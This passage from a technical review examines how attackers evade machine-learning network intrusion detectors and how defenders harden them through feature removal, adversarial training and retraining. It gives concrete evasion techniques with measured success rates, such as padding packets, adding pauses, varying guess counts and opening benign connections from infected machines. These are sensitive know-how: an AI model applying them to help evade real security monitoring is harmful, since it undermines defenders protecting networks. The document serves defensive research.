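The attacker has some influence over what the victim's server sends. Suppose the login server sends 6 packets and 2,400 bytes to open and close a session, plus 2 packets and 200 bytes to answer each guess. Three guesses then produce the 12 packets and 3,000 bytes of the example session, and the attacker can change both totals by making a different number of guesses.

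| Guesses in one connection | Backward packets | Backward bytes | Mean backward packet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2,600 | 325 |
| 3 | 12 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 6 | 18 | 3,600 | 200 |

The attacker never alters a backward packet but can move the packets' mean size between 200 and 325 bytes. This control is coarse because the client must make a whole number of guesses per connection, so it can reach a mean of 280 or 325 bytes but not 300. Making only one guess per connection also triples the number of connections needed to try the same list of passwords.

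The client gains more influence by manipulating timing and packet loss. elShehaby and Matrawy allow their attacker to delay, duplicate and drop packets. A TCP server resends data that the client does not acknowledge, so dropping packets can raise the backward packet count without any unusual request.

The score accounts for indirect control through correlations, but it computes them from recorded traffic, in which nobody was trying to influence the server's replies. If the recorded guessing tool always made three guesses, the attack flows show no relationship between guesses and replies, because neither varies. Benign traffic may show one, but it mixes many services. Login sessions with more forward packets also have more backward packets, while a short request for a large download can bring back thousands. The correlation across all these flows may therefore be weak even if the relationship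 within login sessions is exact.

The score also halves a backward feature's access value when the feature has several correlations, on the assumption that these make it harder to manipulate. In the login session, however, the forward packet count, the forward bytes and the duration all rise with the number of guesses, so the attacker can change them and the backward packet count together by changing that number. With three such correlations, the backward packet count would score about 0.78 and land in the medium class, so a defender who drops only the high class would keep it. An attacker who runs the server can change backward features directly, without relying on correlations.

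Published evasion rates may understate what attackers could achieve by deliberately provoking different replies from the victim, which would give them one more way to change the features. Han and colleagues built their extra packets so that the victim would not answer them, partly to keep the replayed traffic consistent.

### What secrecy is worth

A defender who doubts that the remaining features are safe might hope that the attacker will not find out which ones they are. elShehaby and Matrawy's threat model assumes this secrecy, since the attacker may know the learning algorithm but not the selected features. Yet they also present the defense as independent of what the attacker knows. That is true only if the attacker cannot alter any of the remaining features. Otherwise, part of the protection depends on keeping the selection secret.

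Han and colleagues measured how keeping Kitsune's features secret affects evasion. Their attacker built a feature extractor from the features it knew and others that detectors commonly use, then altered the traffic until these features resembled those of benign traffic. The table shows the share of originally detected malicious traffic that evaded detection after the changes.

| Attack | No features known | Half known | Three quarters known | All known |
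|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 83% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 83% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| SSDP flood | 53% | 69% | 83% | 79% |
| Port scan | 36% | 73% | 77% | 98% |
| Password guessing | 50% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| DDoS (flooding from many machines) | 33% | 41% | 50% | 56% |

On average, keeping all the features secret cut the evasion rate from 84% to 56%, but an attacker who knew half of them reached 72%. In the SSDP flood, the attacker did slightly worse knowing all the features than knowing three quarters of them, so differences of a few percentage points probably mean little.

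Keeping the features secret helps little because the attacker's substitute features measure much the same things. Traffic that resembles benign traffic on one set of size and timing statistics tends to resemble it on another. Han and colleagues add that the features of learned detectors are often public.

The DDoS figures are low because Kitsune's anomaly scores for the original flood were many orders of magnitude higher than for the other attacks. The alterations lowered these scores by an average of 99.99% at every level of attacker knowledge, but between 44% and 67% of the originally detected traffic still scored above the threshold.

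These experiments tested an ordinary detector whose features were hidden, so they do not show how much secrecy would help a detector that had already dropped the features easiest to change. An attacker may then have too few features left to exploit, or may need only a few.

In an experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues, changes to five randomly chosen features succeeded half the time, which suggests that changing a few features can be enough to evade a detector. Their attack, an adaptive version of the older JSMA method, can raise or lower a feature, whichever moves the sample closer to the benign class, while following rules about valid values. elShehaby and Matrawy object that this attack alters the detector's input. Real traffic imposes many more restrictions, including the side effects of each change.

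The objection is fair, but choosing features at random can also make the attack harder. In UNSW-NB15, the attacker can change only the 22 of 47 features that score above 0, so five random features would include about 2.3 of them on average. A real attacker could choose the most useful ones. The five-feature result therefore shows that models can be sensitive to small sets of inputs. It doesn't show whether packets could produce the necessary values, which depends on which features the defender keeps.

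### Signs of an attack or signs of the laboratory

An attacker often cannot change a feature because the attack has to share it with benign traffic. For example, a password-guessing program must contact the login server's address, but so must every employee who logs in. The address should therefore be of little use for detecting malicious logins. In a recorded dataset, however, it can separate attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly if the staged attacks all targeted a machine that benign users rarely visited.

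The same problem affects other inputs:

- **Source address.** *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) links the traffic from outside the CIC-IDS2017 network to four fixed addresses. A model that receives addresses can learn to recognize the attackers' machines.
- **Port.** If staged guessing accounts for most of the login traffic in a recording, the login port almost identifies the attack. On a network where administrators log in all day, it would not.
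- **Time-to-live.** This is a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one. Linux usually starts at 64 and Windows at 128, so a value of 62 suggests a Linux machine two routers away. If one laboratory machine launched every attack, this number can identify it. A real attacker can connect from elsewhere and can set the starting value.

Removing addresses and ports, as Zaro did, avoids the first two problems. Replacing the address with its geographic region, as elShehaby and Matrawy did, hides the exact machine, but in a test network with few machines, the region may still identify the same ones.

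Faults in the datasets also add false clues, which can affect even the features that look safest. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* lists miscalculated features, errors in the attack simulation and wrongly detected protocols among the problems in CIC-IDS2017. The protocol is one of the features that score 0. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) describes a faulty implementation of the flooding tool Hulk, a basic misunderstanding of TCP in CICFlowMeter, and features that researchers believe act as record identifiers. A model can use such a feature to memorize which rows are attacks without learning anything about the traffic.

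A tool that misreads TCP can reverse a flow's two directions, as a timeout can. Each side of a TCP connection closes its own half, so a tool that ends the record at the first closing marker will treat the remaining packets as a new flow. The server may send the first of those packets, which would make it look like the side that opened the connection. A model could also learn to recognize the leftover fragments as a sign of attack.

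Wrong labels can also distort comparisons between detectors. Zaro reports that Engelen and colleagues documented systematic errors in the labels and flow records of CIC-IDS2017, and that Lanvin and colleagues showed that such errors substantially change the reported performance of detectors. The corrected release has a separate label for attempted attacks, which Zaro counted as benign on the advice of the dataset's maintainers. Without such a correction, a detector gets credit for flagging flows that did not carry out an attack, and one that ignores them appears to miss attacks.

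Random splitting hides some of these problems because it puts almost identical flows from one attack session in both the training and test sets. Zaro therefore repeated the experiment with the earliest 70% of each family's flows for training and the latest 30% for testing. A small neural network's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, and the random forest's from 100% to 99.5%. The forest's false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% at the same threshold. Splitting by time cannot show whether a detector relies on a laboratory's fixed addresses or machine settings, because these stay the same throughout, but testing on a different network can. Zaro cites earlier work in which detectors lost a large part of their performance on a different network, although differences between networks can cause such a loss even without recording errors.

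The botnet detectors of Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues show another sign of overfitting. The smallest alteration, which added one second, one byte, one packet or some combination of these, cut average recall from about 97% to 45% or less. An extra second of connection time hardly makes a botnet harmless or unrecognizable, so the forests had probably learned narrow ranges of values that the recorded malware happened to produce.

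Good results from features that score 0 are therefore ambiguous. elShehaby and Matrawy's models lost almost no F1 when trained only on such features. The features may describe something attacks cannot avoid, or they may describe where and how researchers staged those attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy's padding test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because padding also leaves a laboratory address or a wrong protocol value unchanged. A stronger test would train a model on the same features and measure its recall and false alarms on another network.

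Published results from different studies are not a reliable way to compare feature sets. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the class distributions reported in studies of CIC-IDS2017 and found no two alike. If one study reports a higher F1 with a reduced feature set than another reports with the full set, the difference may come from the mix of traffic.

### The cost in false alarms

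Removing features makes some malicious and benign flows look the same. A bot's request to a web server and an employee's may use the same protocol, port and connection state, and differ mainly in size and duration. Without those two features, the detector has to flag both or allow both. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, warn that most defenses can make a detector worse when nobody is attacking it, typically by raising false positives.

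Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues retrained their random forest botnet detectors without the four features their simulated attacker changed (duration, packet count, incoming bytes and outgoing bytes). On unaltered traffic, the average scores changed as follows.

| | All features | Four removed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.977 | 0.850 |
| Recall | 0.968 | 0.897 |
| F1 | 0.973 | 0.873 |
| False alarms per 1,000 malicious flows | about 22 | about 159 |

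The last row is approximate because it is calculated from precision and recall averaged over six detectors. False alarms rose about sevenfold, and the detectors missed 71 more of every thousand malicious flows. The training sets held 20 benign flows for every malicious one. If the test sets had the same ratio, the false-positive rate rose from about 0.1% to 0.8%. On a network with a larger share of benign traffic, precision would be even lower.

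The researchers call the false-positive rate after feature removal unacceptable and use it to argue for their own defense, which keeps all the features. But they tested the reduced detectors only on unaltered traffic, so their comparison does not measure how much the removal protected against evasion. It probably helped less than the names of the four features suggest. The original list also includes total bytes, bytes per second, bytes per packet, packets per second and the ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes, but the researchers do not name these among the removed features. If these features stayed in, adding bytes or delays would still change the detector's inputs.

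Removing all nine would close that route but would probably cause more false alarms. The remaining features would mostly be ports, address types, flow direction, protocol, service markings and connection state. An operator who runs the command server can choose its port, and changing it could alter both the port number and the port type that the model receives.

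## Training on altered traffic

Deleting a feature removes its information from every flow, even when no one is trying to evade detection. In the botnet experiment, this multiplied false alarms by about seven. Adversarial training keeps the features. The defender alters recorded attacks as an evader might, keeps them labeled malicious, and trains the detector on them together with ordinary traffic. Han and colleagues got only small and unstable gains when they tried this with Kitsune. The result depends heavily on which alterations the defender generates, how many, and whether the defender generates new ones as the detector changes.

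### The worst version of each flow

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters *θ* that give the lowest average loss over the training flows. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's score for a feature vector *x* moves away from the correct label *y*. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst altered version of each flow. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, use the standard objective:

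min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], where |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every feature *i*

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change *δ* that makes the model *f* most wrong about a flow. The outer minimum represents the defender, who adjusts the model's parameters to limit that error. E is the average over the training data, and *ε* is the most any one feature may change.

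The limit *ε* comes from research on images, where every pixel has the same scale and an attacker can change any of them. It fits traffic badly. Nasir and colleagues rescaled their numerical features so that one unit equals one standard deviation, and set *ε* to 0.3. If the standard deviation of flow duration is 20 seconds, the simulated attacker can make the six-second login session last anywhere from 0 to 12 seconds, although the attacker of Han and colleagues could stretch it to 30. The same limit also lets the simulated attacker shift the protocol code to a meaningless value or change how many packets the victim's server sent.

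An objective for network traffic should search over real modifications. Let *z* be the original packets, *φ* the feature extraction, and *R*(*z*) the set of realizable changes, meaning those that the attacker can make to *z* while the protocol and the attack still work:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *T* in *R*(*z*) of *L*(*f*(*φ*(*T*(*z*)); *θ*), *y*) ]

For benign flows, *R*(*z*) allows no changes, because evaders have no reason to make ordinary traffic look malicious. The model therefore trains on unaltered benign flows and the most deceptive versions of attacks.

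A defender could try to avoid the hard work of describing *R*(*z*) by training against a larger set that includes impossible changes. elShehaby and Matrawy sort attacks into four nested levels and argue that a defense against an outer level covers the levels inside it. At the outermost level, the attacker edits features freely. At the next, the edits respect ranges and correlations. The third also requires real packets that the network will carry, and the innermost also requires that the attack still work. The argument is mathematically sound, since the worst case over a set is at least as bad as the worst case over any part of it. But a fixed limit on each feature doesn't give a set that contains *R*(*z*). In the login session example, it allows impossible protocol codes and rules out a 30-second session. Training on a set that does contain *R*(*z*) along with impossible changes teaches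 the model to flag flows that no attacker could send, some of which may resemble benign traffic.

### Keeping the altered samples realistic

The simplest way to restrict the inner maximum is to hold fixed the features that the attacker cannot change, by setting *δ*ᵢ to 0 for each. Limits can also be one-way. If the attacker can delay packets but not speed them up, *δ*ᵢ for the duration cannot be negative. These limits add almost no computation. But the other features can still move independently of each other, so an attack could double the login session's duration without lowering its byte rate.

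Projection deals with that by replacing the vector with a nearby valid one after each step of the simulated attack. Packet counts become whole numbers, values outside their allowed range move to the nearest limit, and the program recomputes rates and totals from the quantities they depend on. Zaro's recomputation after every attack step was a projection of this kind.

A softer variant subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective whenever the vector breaks a rule. Alhussien and colleagues, whose attacks elShehaby and Matrawy reused, did this with four types of rule: which features can change, which values they may take, how they depend on each other, and how closely the altered data must follow the original distribution. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and according to elShehaby and Matrawy, 25% of the samples from the constrained C&W attack still did not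 resemble valid traffic. The fourth rule can also be too strict, since an attacker can send flows unlike any in the recording.

The most faithful method alters the packets and extracts the features again. Because the features are computed from packets, every resulting vector is one that packets can produce, and it includes all the side effects of the alteration. *Robustifying ML-powered network classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) takes this approach with a system that generates valid packet sequences and retrains the classifier on them. The search for damaging changes is slower, since gradients can't be computed back to the packets.

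Altered traffic can also consist of valid packets and yet no longer work as an attack. elShehaby and Matrawy give the example of a flooding attack with such long delays between packets that it no longer floods its target. Training on such samples labeled as malicious teaches the detector to raise alarms about slow, harmless connections. The defender also needs a live server to learn how altering the traffic would change the victim's replies.

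### One round of training

For a neural network, one round goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training flows, for example 64.
2. Give each malicious flow a small random change within the allowed set.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Move each changeable feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then bring the vector back into the allowed set. Repeat this several times.
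4. Compute the loss on the original flows and on the altered flows, with the same labels, and average the two.
5. Update the parameters to reduce that average.
6. Go on to the next batch and attack the updated model.

Steps 2 and 3 are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Nasir and colleagues follow this outline with ten attack steps per batch, but they also alter benign flows and enforce only the limit *ε*.

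The share of altered samples in the training data determines how the detector scores flows that could be either benign or malicious. Suppose 1,000 benign training flows have the same features as a slowed-down login attack, so no amount of training can separate the two. If the defender adds 100 altered attacks with those features, 9% of the matching flows are malicious, and a well-fitted model scores them all at about 0.09. If the defender adds 4,000, the share is 80%, and a detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5 catches the attacks but also raises false alarms on all 1,000 benign flows.

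Defenders often strengthen the attack gradually during training, because strong attacks at the start can keep a model from learning the ordinary differences between benign and malicious traffic. Nasir and colleagues raised *ε*, the limit on how far an attack can move each feature, evenly from 0.015 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to 0.3 in the twentieth. An attack can be weaker than its limit suggests, though. Their PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point. Only a feature that started near the edge of the allowed range could reach a change of 0.3.

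The last choice is whether to keep generating altered samples as the model changes. Suppose the detector recognizes password guessing mainly by its small forward packets, so the simulated attack pads them. After training on the padded sessions, the detector may rely on the short gaps between packets instead. An attacker who can no longer evade it by padding might succeed by adding pauses between packets, and a defender who generated samples only once has no examples with pauses.

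Generating new samples for each batch slows training by an amount that depends on the attack. Nasir and colleagues trained for 20 epochs in 24 minutes without altered samples and in 56 minutes with new PGD samples for every batch. Slower attacks make this impractical. With ZOO, elShehaby and Matrawy needed about 40 minutes to produce one set of samples, so producing a new set for each of 20 epochs would take more than 13 hours.

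### Low success rates and an unanswered question

elShehaby and Matrawy ran adversarial training on UNSW-NB15 as a comparison for their masking defense. From 27,544 training samples they generated 12,666 altered ones with each of the two constrained attacks, ZOO and C&W.

| | ZOO | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate the samples | 40 min 23 s | 44 min 10 s |
| Attack success rate before training | 19.79% (897 of 4,533) | 59.70% (2,706 of 4,533) |
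| Attack success rate after training | 0.81% (17 of 2,110) | 3.89% (82 of 2,110) |

Success rates fell by more than 90% in both cases. The test sets before and after differ in size, so the rates cover different samples, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The meaning of the low rates depends on which model the 2,110 test samples targeted, which elShehaby and Matrawy do not say. They describe only one round of generating training samples. If they ran ZOO and C&W against the retrained model, the attacks found few ways around it. If they reused altered samples made against the original model, the low rates show that the retrained model recognizes alterations aimed at the original, which is much easier than resisting new attacks.

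They also report no accuracy or false-positive rate for the retrained models. Those figures matter because a detector can catch more altered attacks by flagging more traffic of every kind, including benign traffic. With nearly one altered sample for every two training samples, some shift in that direction is plausible.

elShehaby and Matrawy prefer masking, partly because it takes no time to generate samples and partly because adversarial training mainly protects against the attacks it includes. The time is a minor objection for a detector that its owner retrains once a day, since 40 minutes fits easily into a night.

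### Repeated attacks and layer-wise regularization

Nasir and colleagues also used UNSW-NB15 but generated new attacks for every training batch, and their results look far worse. The table gives the share of all test flows, benign and malicious, that each network classified correctly. In the transfer test, the attack samples came from a surrogate model.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
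|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| Adversarial with layer-wise regularization | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Adversarial training roughly tripled accuracy under PGD without reducing accuracy on unaltered traffic. But even the best network misclassified about 67% of the flows under PGD, while random guessing would misclassify about half.

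Most of the gap between this 67% and elShehaby and Matrawy's 4% or less probably comes from differences between the tests. Nasir and colleagues' PGD attacker knows the model's parameters and may change any feature, including those that describe the victim's replies and the protocol, which exaggerates what an intruder could do. The small step size has the opposite effect. PGD is normally stronger than FGSM, which takes a single full-size step, yet it did slightly less damage to both adversarially trained networks. A PGD attack with larger steps might have lowered their accuracy further.

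The layer-wise method is meant to strengthen the parts of the network that an attack disturbs most. Their network has two hidden layers, which transform the features one after the other before the final score. For each layer *l*, Nasir and colleagues compare its output *h*ₗ for the original flow with its output for the altered flow:

*V*ₗ = average over the batch of ‖*h*ₗ(*x* + *δ*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖ / ‖*h*ₗ(*x*)‖

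A value of 0.12 means the attack changes the layer's output by about 12% of its size. The method adds 0.3 × (*w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂) to the training loss, which should reduce the disturbance in both layers. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ start at 1, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. This is meant to give the more vulnerable layer the stronger penalty.

Training lowers the loss, and because the disturbance *V*ₗ is never negative, the quickest way to lower *w*ₗ*V*ₗ is to lower *w*ₗ. Both weights therefore fell throughout training, passed zero, and ended at about −19.3 and −19.1. At these values, the added term contributed about −1.4 to the loss, and the network could have lowered the loss further by letting attacks disturb its layers more. Nasir and colleagues interpret the larger negative weight on the first layer as stronger pressure to protect it, but a negative weight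 rewards disturbance, so the first layer had the stronger reward for being disturbed.

The disturbance still decreased, from 0.156 to 0.125 in the first layer and from 0.172 to 0.114 in the second. This may be because another part of the loss directly penalizes differences between the last hidden layer's outputs for original and altered flows. When Nasir and colleagues added their components one at a time, the adaptive weights alone raised accuracy under attack from about 28.7% to 30.9%, and extra classifiers attached to the hidden layers raised it to 30.0%. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. The full method lengthened each epoch from 2.8 to 3.3 minutes.

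### Decision trees with a price on each change

The training round above needs a gradient, and decision trees don't have a useful one. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a flow lasted longer than 8 seconds, so its score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps. This is a practical problem because random forests are among the most common intrusion detectors.

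Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) present a method for training tree ensembles in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*. As elShehaby and Matrawy describe it, the training accounts for how hard each feature is to manipulate, and the difficulty of raising a feature can differ from that of lowering it.

How far an attacker can change a feature affects which split a decision tree should use. Suppose that the guessing sessions in the training data last 6 seconds, and that the tree can treat either sessions longer than 8 seconds or sessions shorter than 3 seconds as benign. Suppose also that both splits separate the same number of benign flows from the attacks in recorded traffic. An attacker can easily add up to 24 seconds of pauses, but shortening a session is harder because the client has to wait for the server's prompts. If the attacker can save at most 1 second, every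 guessing session can get past the 8-second threshold, but none can get below 3 seconds. A tree trained to account for these limits uses the 3-second threshold.

A single limit for both directions would miss this. If the attacker could change the duration by 4 seconds either way, the session could last 2 or 10 seconds and cross both thresholds, so neither question would look safer. The perturb-ability score also gives each feature a single number. It rates duration as easy to change in UNSW-NB15, so a defender who follows it drops duration entirely. Separate limits for each direction let the detector keep using duration in the direction that is harder for the attacker to change. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that their defense works with any model and adds nothing to training, while the method of Chen and colleagues works only for tree ensembles.

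Someone still has to specify how hard each feature is for an attacker to change, and for backward features the right value differs between password guessing and a botnet. A defender who uses the same values for both must either underestimate the botnet operator or give up useful information about password guessing. Separate detectors for separate attacks, such as the botnet forests of Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, could each use their own values.

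### Extra benign connections for graph detectors

An attacker can also hide a malicious flow without altering it, if the detector judges each flow by the flows around it. A graph detector represents endpoints as nodes and flows as edges between them. E-GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, summarizes the flows around each node and classifies a flow partly from the summaries of its two endpoints. If an infected machine opens a few ordinary connections to other hosts, these summaries change, which may change how the detector classifies the machine's malicious flows.

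Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, trained E-GraphSAGE to withstand evasion by altered traffic. They trained it on the original traffic for 100 epochs, then for another 100 epochs with added copies of benign flows. In each copy, they replaced both endpoints with nodes that have very few connections, but kept the flow statistics and the benign label. They raised the number of added flows every 20 epochs. They chose nodes with few connections because attackers may target them, since a few extra connections change the surroundings of these nodes the most.

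This procedure has no inner maximum because it does not search for the connections that would do the most harm. It therefore takes little compute, and the defender does not have to guess the attacker's exact method. The altered flows are benign, whereas adversarial training for ordinary flow detectors alters the attacks. The network learns that an unusual benign connection nearby is weak evidence of whether a flow is malicious. Each set of statistics comes from a recorded flow, so real packets produced it. Its combination with the new endpoints may still be impossible, because the procedure does not check that a service is running at the new destination.

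Galli and colleagues tested one detector for each of five botnets in CTU-13 and eight attack types in TON-IoT, a dataset that includes traffic from connected devices. The simulated attacker controlled an infected machine and did not know about the defense. It opened either benign or malicious connections to random hosts, or added new nodes to the graph.

Benign connections reduced detection the most in nearly all cases. The original detector caught every Menti botnet flow in the unaltered traffic, but benign connections reduced its average detection rate to 0.027. The hardened detector averaged 0.926, which corresponds to about 523 of the 565 malicious flows in the test set, compared with about 15 for the original.

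Extra malicious connections were less useful to the attacker. Detection often recovered as their number grew, because many malicious flows from one machine form a pattern that is easier to detect. New nodes had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100.

Training on altered traffic worked best for Menti. Galli and colleagues report the clearest gains for Rbot, Menti, Murlo, flooding from many machines, and password attacks. The gains were less clear for the other eight of the thirteen detectors. None of the hardened detectors caught all the malicious traffic under attack. An attacker who knew how the training worked could also choose connections unlike those used in training, for example to busy servers instead of rarely contacted nodes.

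On unaltered traffic, the hardened detectors had about the same F1 as the originals. The average rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT. But average precision fell slightly on both datasets while recall rose, so the detectors raised more true and false alarms. This change is hard to see from F1 alone, especially for the botnet Virut.

| Virut, unaltered traffic | Original | Hardened |
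|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| Recall | 0.913 | 0.944 |
| F1 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| False alarms per 1,000 malicious flows | about 20 | about 53 |

The last row is calculated from the precision and recall, using the dataset's ratio of ten benign flows to each malicious one. The false-positive rate rose from about 0.2% to 0.5%. On a network with a thousand benign flows for every malicious one, that would mean about 5 false alarms for each attack flow instead of 2.

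### Retraining without altered samples

Operators retrain detectors because traffic changes. In their 2026 draft on the practicality of evasion, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that this routine retraining already weakens attacks. An attacker who wants to use the model's gradients needs time to learn about the model and prepare the traffic, and the detector may have new parameters by then.

The experiment used three detectors, two neural networks and a linear SVM, on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. The detectors trained on one day's traffic and then retrained daily on a random sample of the new day's data mixed with data from earlier days. The mixing keeps a model from forgetting attacks missing from the latest traffic. The attacker had full knowledge of the model on day *n* and used it to alter feature vectors with three gradient-based methods: FGSM, PGD and BIM.

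On day *n* the attacks worked well, especially against the SVM. One day later, with the attacker still using the old gradients, all three detectors recovered to more than 90% accuracy and F1, and they stayed there the next day. None of the retraining data included altered samples.

elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recovery by the way gradient attacks work. These attacks push a flow in a direction that matches the model's weights, usually just past the boundary between malicious and benign. When retraining shifts the weights, the boundary moves and the direction no longer fits. They go so far as to suggest that, against a model that keeps changing, a carefully computed alteration may be worth little more than random noise.

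That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because random alterations sometimes work. Blind padding evaded an SVM in their own perturb-ability experiments. Han and colleagues also evaded detectors using a surrogate model, without querying them. Retraining does not make such an attacker's knowledge obsolete, because the attacker never had the exact weights.

The experiment also covered only three days of a staged dataset, in which researchers ran different attacks on different days, so the model may have changed more from one day to the next than it would on a network with steadier traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that the benefit depends on the model, the data, the attack and the method of retraining. Some altered samples may keep working after an update, and some flows that the old model classified correctly may become vulnerable.

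Periodic retraining makes the attacker's information out of date, whereas adversarial training is supposed to help even when that information is current. A defender can combine the two simply by generating new altered samples against each day's model before the next update. elShehaby and Matrawy mention a related method, adaptive continuous adversarial training, which adds newly detected altered samples to the ongoing training.

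Both need correct labels for recent traffic. The public dataset includes labels for every day, but an operator has to rely on analysts and on the detector's own alarms. If analysts and the detector both missed an attack, it would be labeled benign in the next day's training data, and retraining would teach the detector to let similar flows through.

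## Whether trained robustness carries over to other attacks

A detector retrained on altered attacks learns only from the alterations its defender generated. An intruder may alter traffic in other ways or use a kind of attack missing from the training data. Researchers have tested both cases and found that a detector's score on new alterations does not reliably predict its score on new kinds of attack.

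### The region that training covers

A detector trained on password-guessing sessions with padded packets may still miss sessions that have been slowed down, because all its training examples of long gaps between packets come from employees typing by hand. Generating fresh samples for every batch does not help if the generator can only pad packets, because padding does not lengthen the gaps between them.

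Training on the altered versions of an attack that the defender's generator finds lowers the detector's error on those versions and usually on close variants, since similar inputs tend to get similar scores. Other versions that an intruder can produce stay unprotected. The generator may miss them because its distance limit is too small, because it cannot make that kind of change, or because its search stops at the easiest evasion.

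In an early example, *NAttack!*, Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020) used alerts from a security company instead of flows. They trained a classifier to decide from 26 features which alerts pointed to real attacks. For training they used a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks compete. One learns to produce artificial attack records that pass as harmless, and the other, which becomes the classifier, learns to label them as attacks. Of the 50 records in each training batch, 20 were artificial. The classifier reached a recall of 91–92% on attacks and a precision of 85–89%.

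They then attacked it with FGSM, applied in 500 tiny steps to 1,000 attack records, and it classified 96% of them as harmless. Each feature, scaled from −1 to 1, changed by at most 0.025 (500 steps of 0.00005), though the paper gives 0.0025. When the attack left the three most influential features unchanged, it still succeeded on 41% of the records.

The artificial records probably helped little because the generator imitates attack records in general, whereas FGSM starts from one real record and looks for a small change that evades the classifier. But Piplai and colleagues did not attack a classifier trained without the artificial records, so training on them may have helped somewhat. The 96% also probably includes attacks that the classifier missed even before they were edited, since 96% is higher than the classifier's recall. Piplai and colleagues also did not check whether a real event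 could produce the edited records.

### Unrealistic training against a realistic botnet attack

Realistic altered samples are hard to produce, so a defender would like to train on unrealistic ones, which are easier to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether this protects against realistic attacks by the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets from CTU-13 in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

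Their realistic attack was FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea (2019) had designed for a detector that scores a machine's traffic over a time window instead of single flows. For each of 17 common ports, the detector receives the totals, minima and maxima of the bytes, packets and durations of the machine's connections, 756 features in all. The attacker controls an infected machine and can only add connections to it, so the botnet keeps working. FENCE finds the port where extra traffic would lower the detector's score the most, adds connections there, and recomputes every feature that depends on them. It stays within limits such as the maximum packet size.

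The unrealistic attack was PGD, which changes each modifiable feature without regard to the others. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked both attacks against a list of rules, such as that total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. All the FENCE samples satisfied the rules, and none of the PGD samples did. PGD took 0.12 seconds per sample and FENCE took 0.95.

Both attacks could change the standardized features by a Euclidean distance of at most 12. In Chernikova and Oprea's own tests on Neris, an undefended network's AUC was 0.98 without an attack, 0.93 at distance 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. At distances above 10, successful evasions needed no more than 12 extra connections.

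For each botnet, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained one network without altered samples, one with PGD samples and one with FENCE samples, each for ten epochs. The attacks took 5 steps during training, but FENCE took 100 in the test.

| Botnet | Altered samples in training | AUC on unaltered traffic | FENCE success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | None | 0.975 | 100% |
| Neris | PGD | 0.973 | 0% |
| Neris | FENCE | 0.966 | 0% |
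| Rbot | None | 0.635 | 15.2% |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.635 | 0% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 0.596 | 0% |
| Virut | None | 0.800 | 29.2% |
| Virut | PGD | 0.788 | 0% |
| Virut | FENCE | 0.719 | 0% |

Training on unrealistic attacks protected the detectors as well as training on realistic ones did, and it reduced AUC less. The paper's running text gives slightly different figures, including a gain of 96% from PGD training and 95.3% from FENCE training, so the attacks' true success rates may be a few percent instead of zero.

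Dyrmishi and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, so the training's effect on false alarms is unknown. AUC doesn't show this effect, because if training raised the scores of all traffic by the same amount, the detector would catch more altered attacks and cause more false alarms, but its AUC would stay the same. The Rbot detector's AUC was identical to four digits before and after PGD training, which is consistent with such a shift but doesn't prove one. Its AUC of 0.635 is also not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, so robustness adds little to that detector.

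### Where the altered samples lie

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the result to the location of the samples. They compared the directions in which the two attacks moved the same botnet sample, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also measured each attack's "aggressiveness", which is how far it moved a sample as a fraction of the distance to the nearest benign sample that the detector classified correctly.

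| Botnet | Cosine similarity of PGD and FENCE | Aggressiveness of PGD | Aggressiveness of FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The directions agree closely. In a space with hundreds of features, two unrelated directions would usually have a cosine similarity near 0. The agreement appears to come from a single feature, the number of bytes sent on port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic. Both attacks changed this feature the most, although PGD also changed every other changeable feature slightly, while FENCE left most features unchanged. Training on PGD samples therefore corrected the weakness that FENCE exploits.

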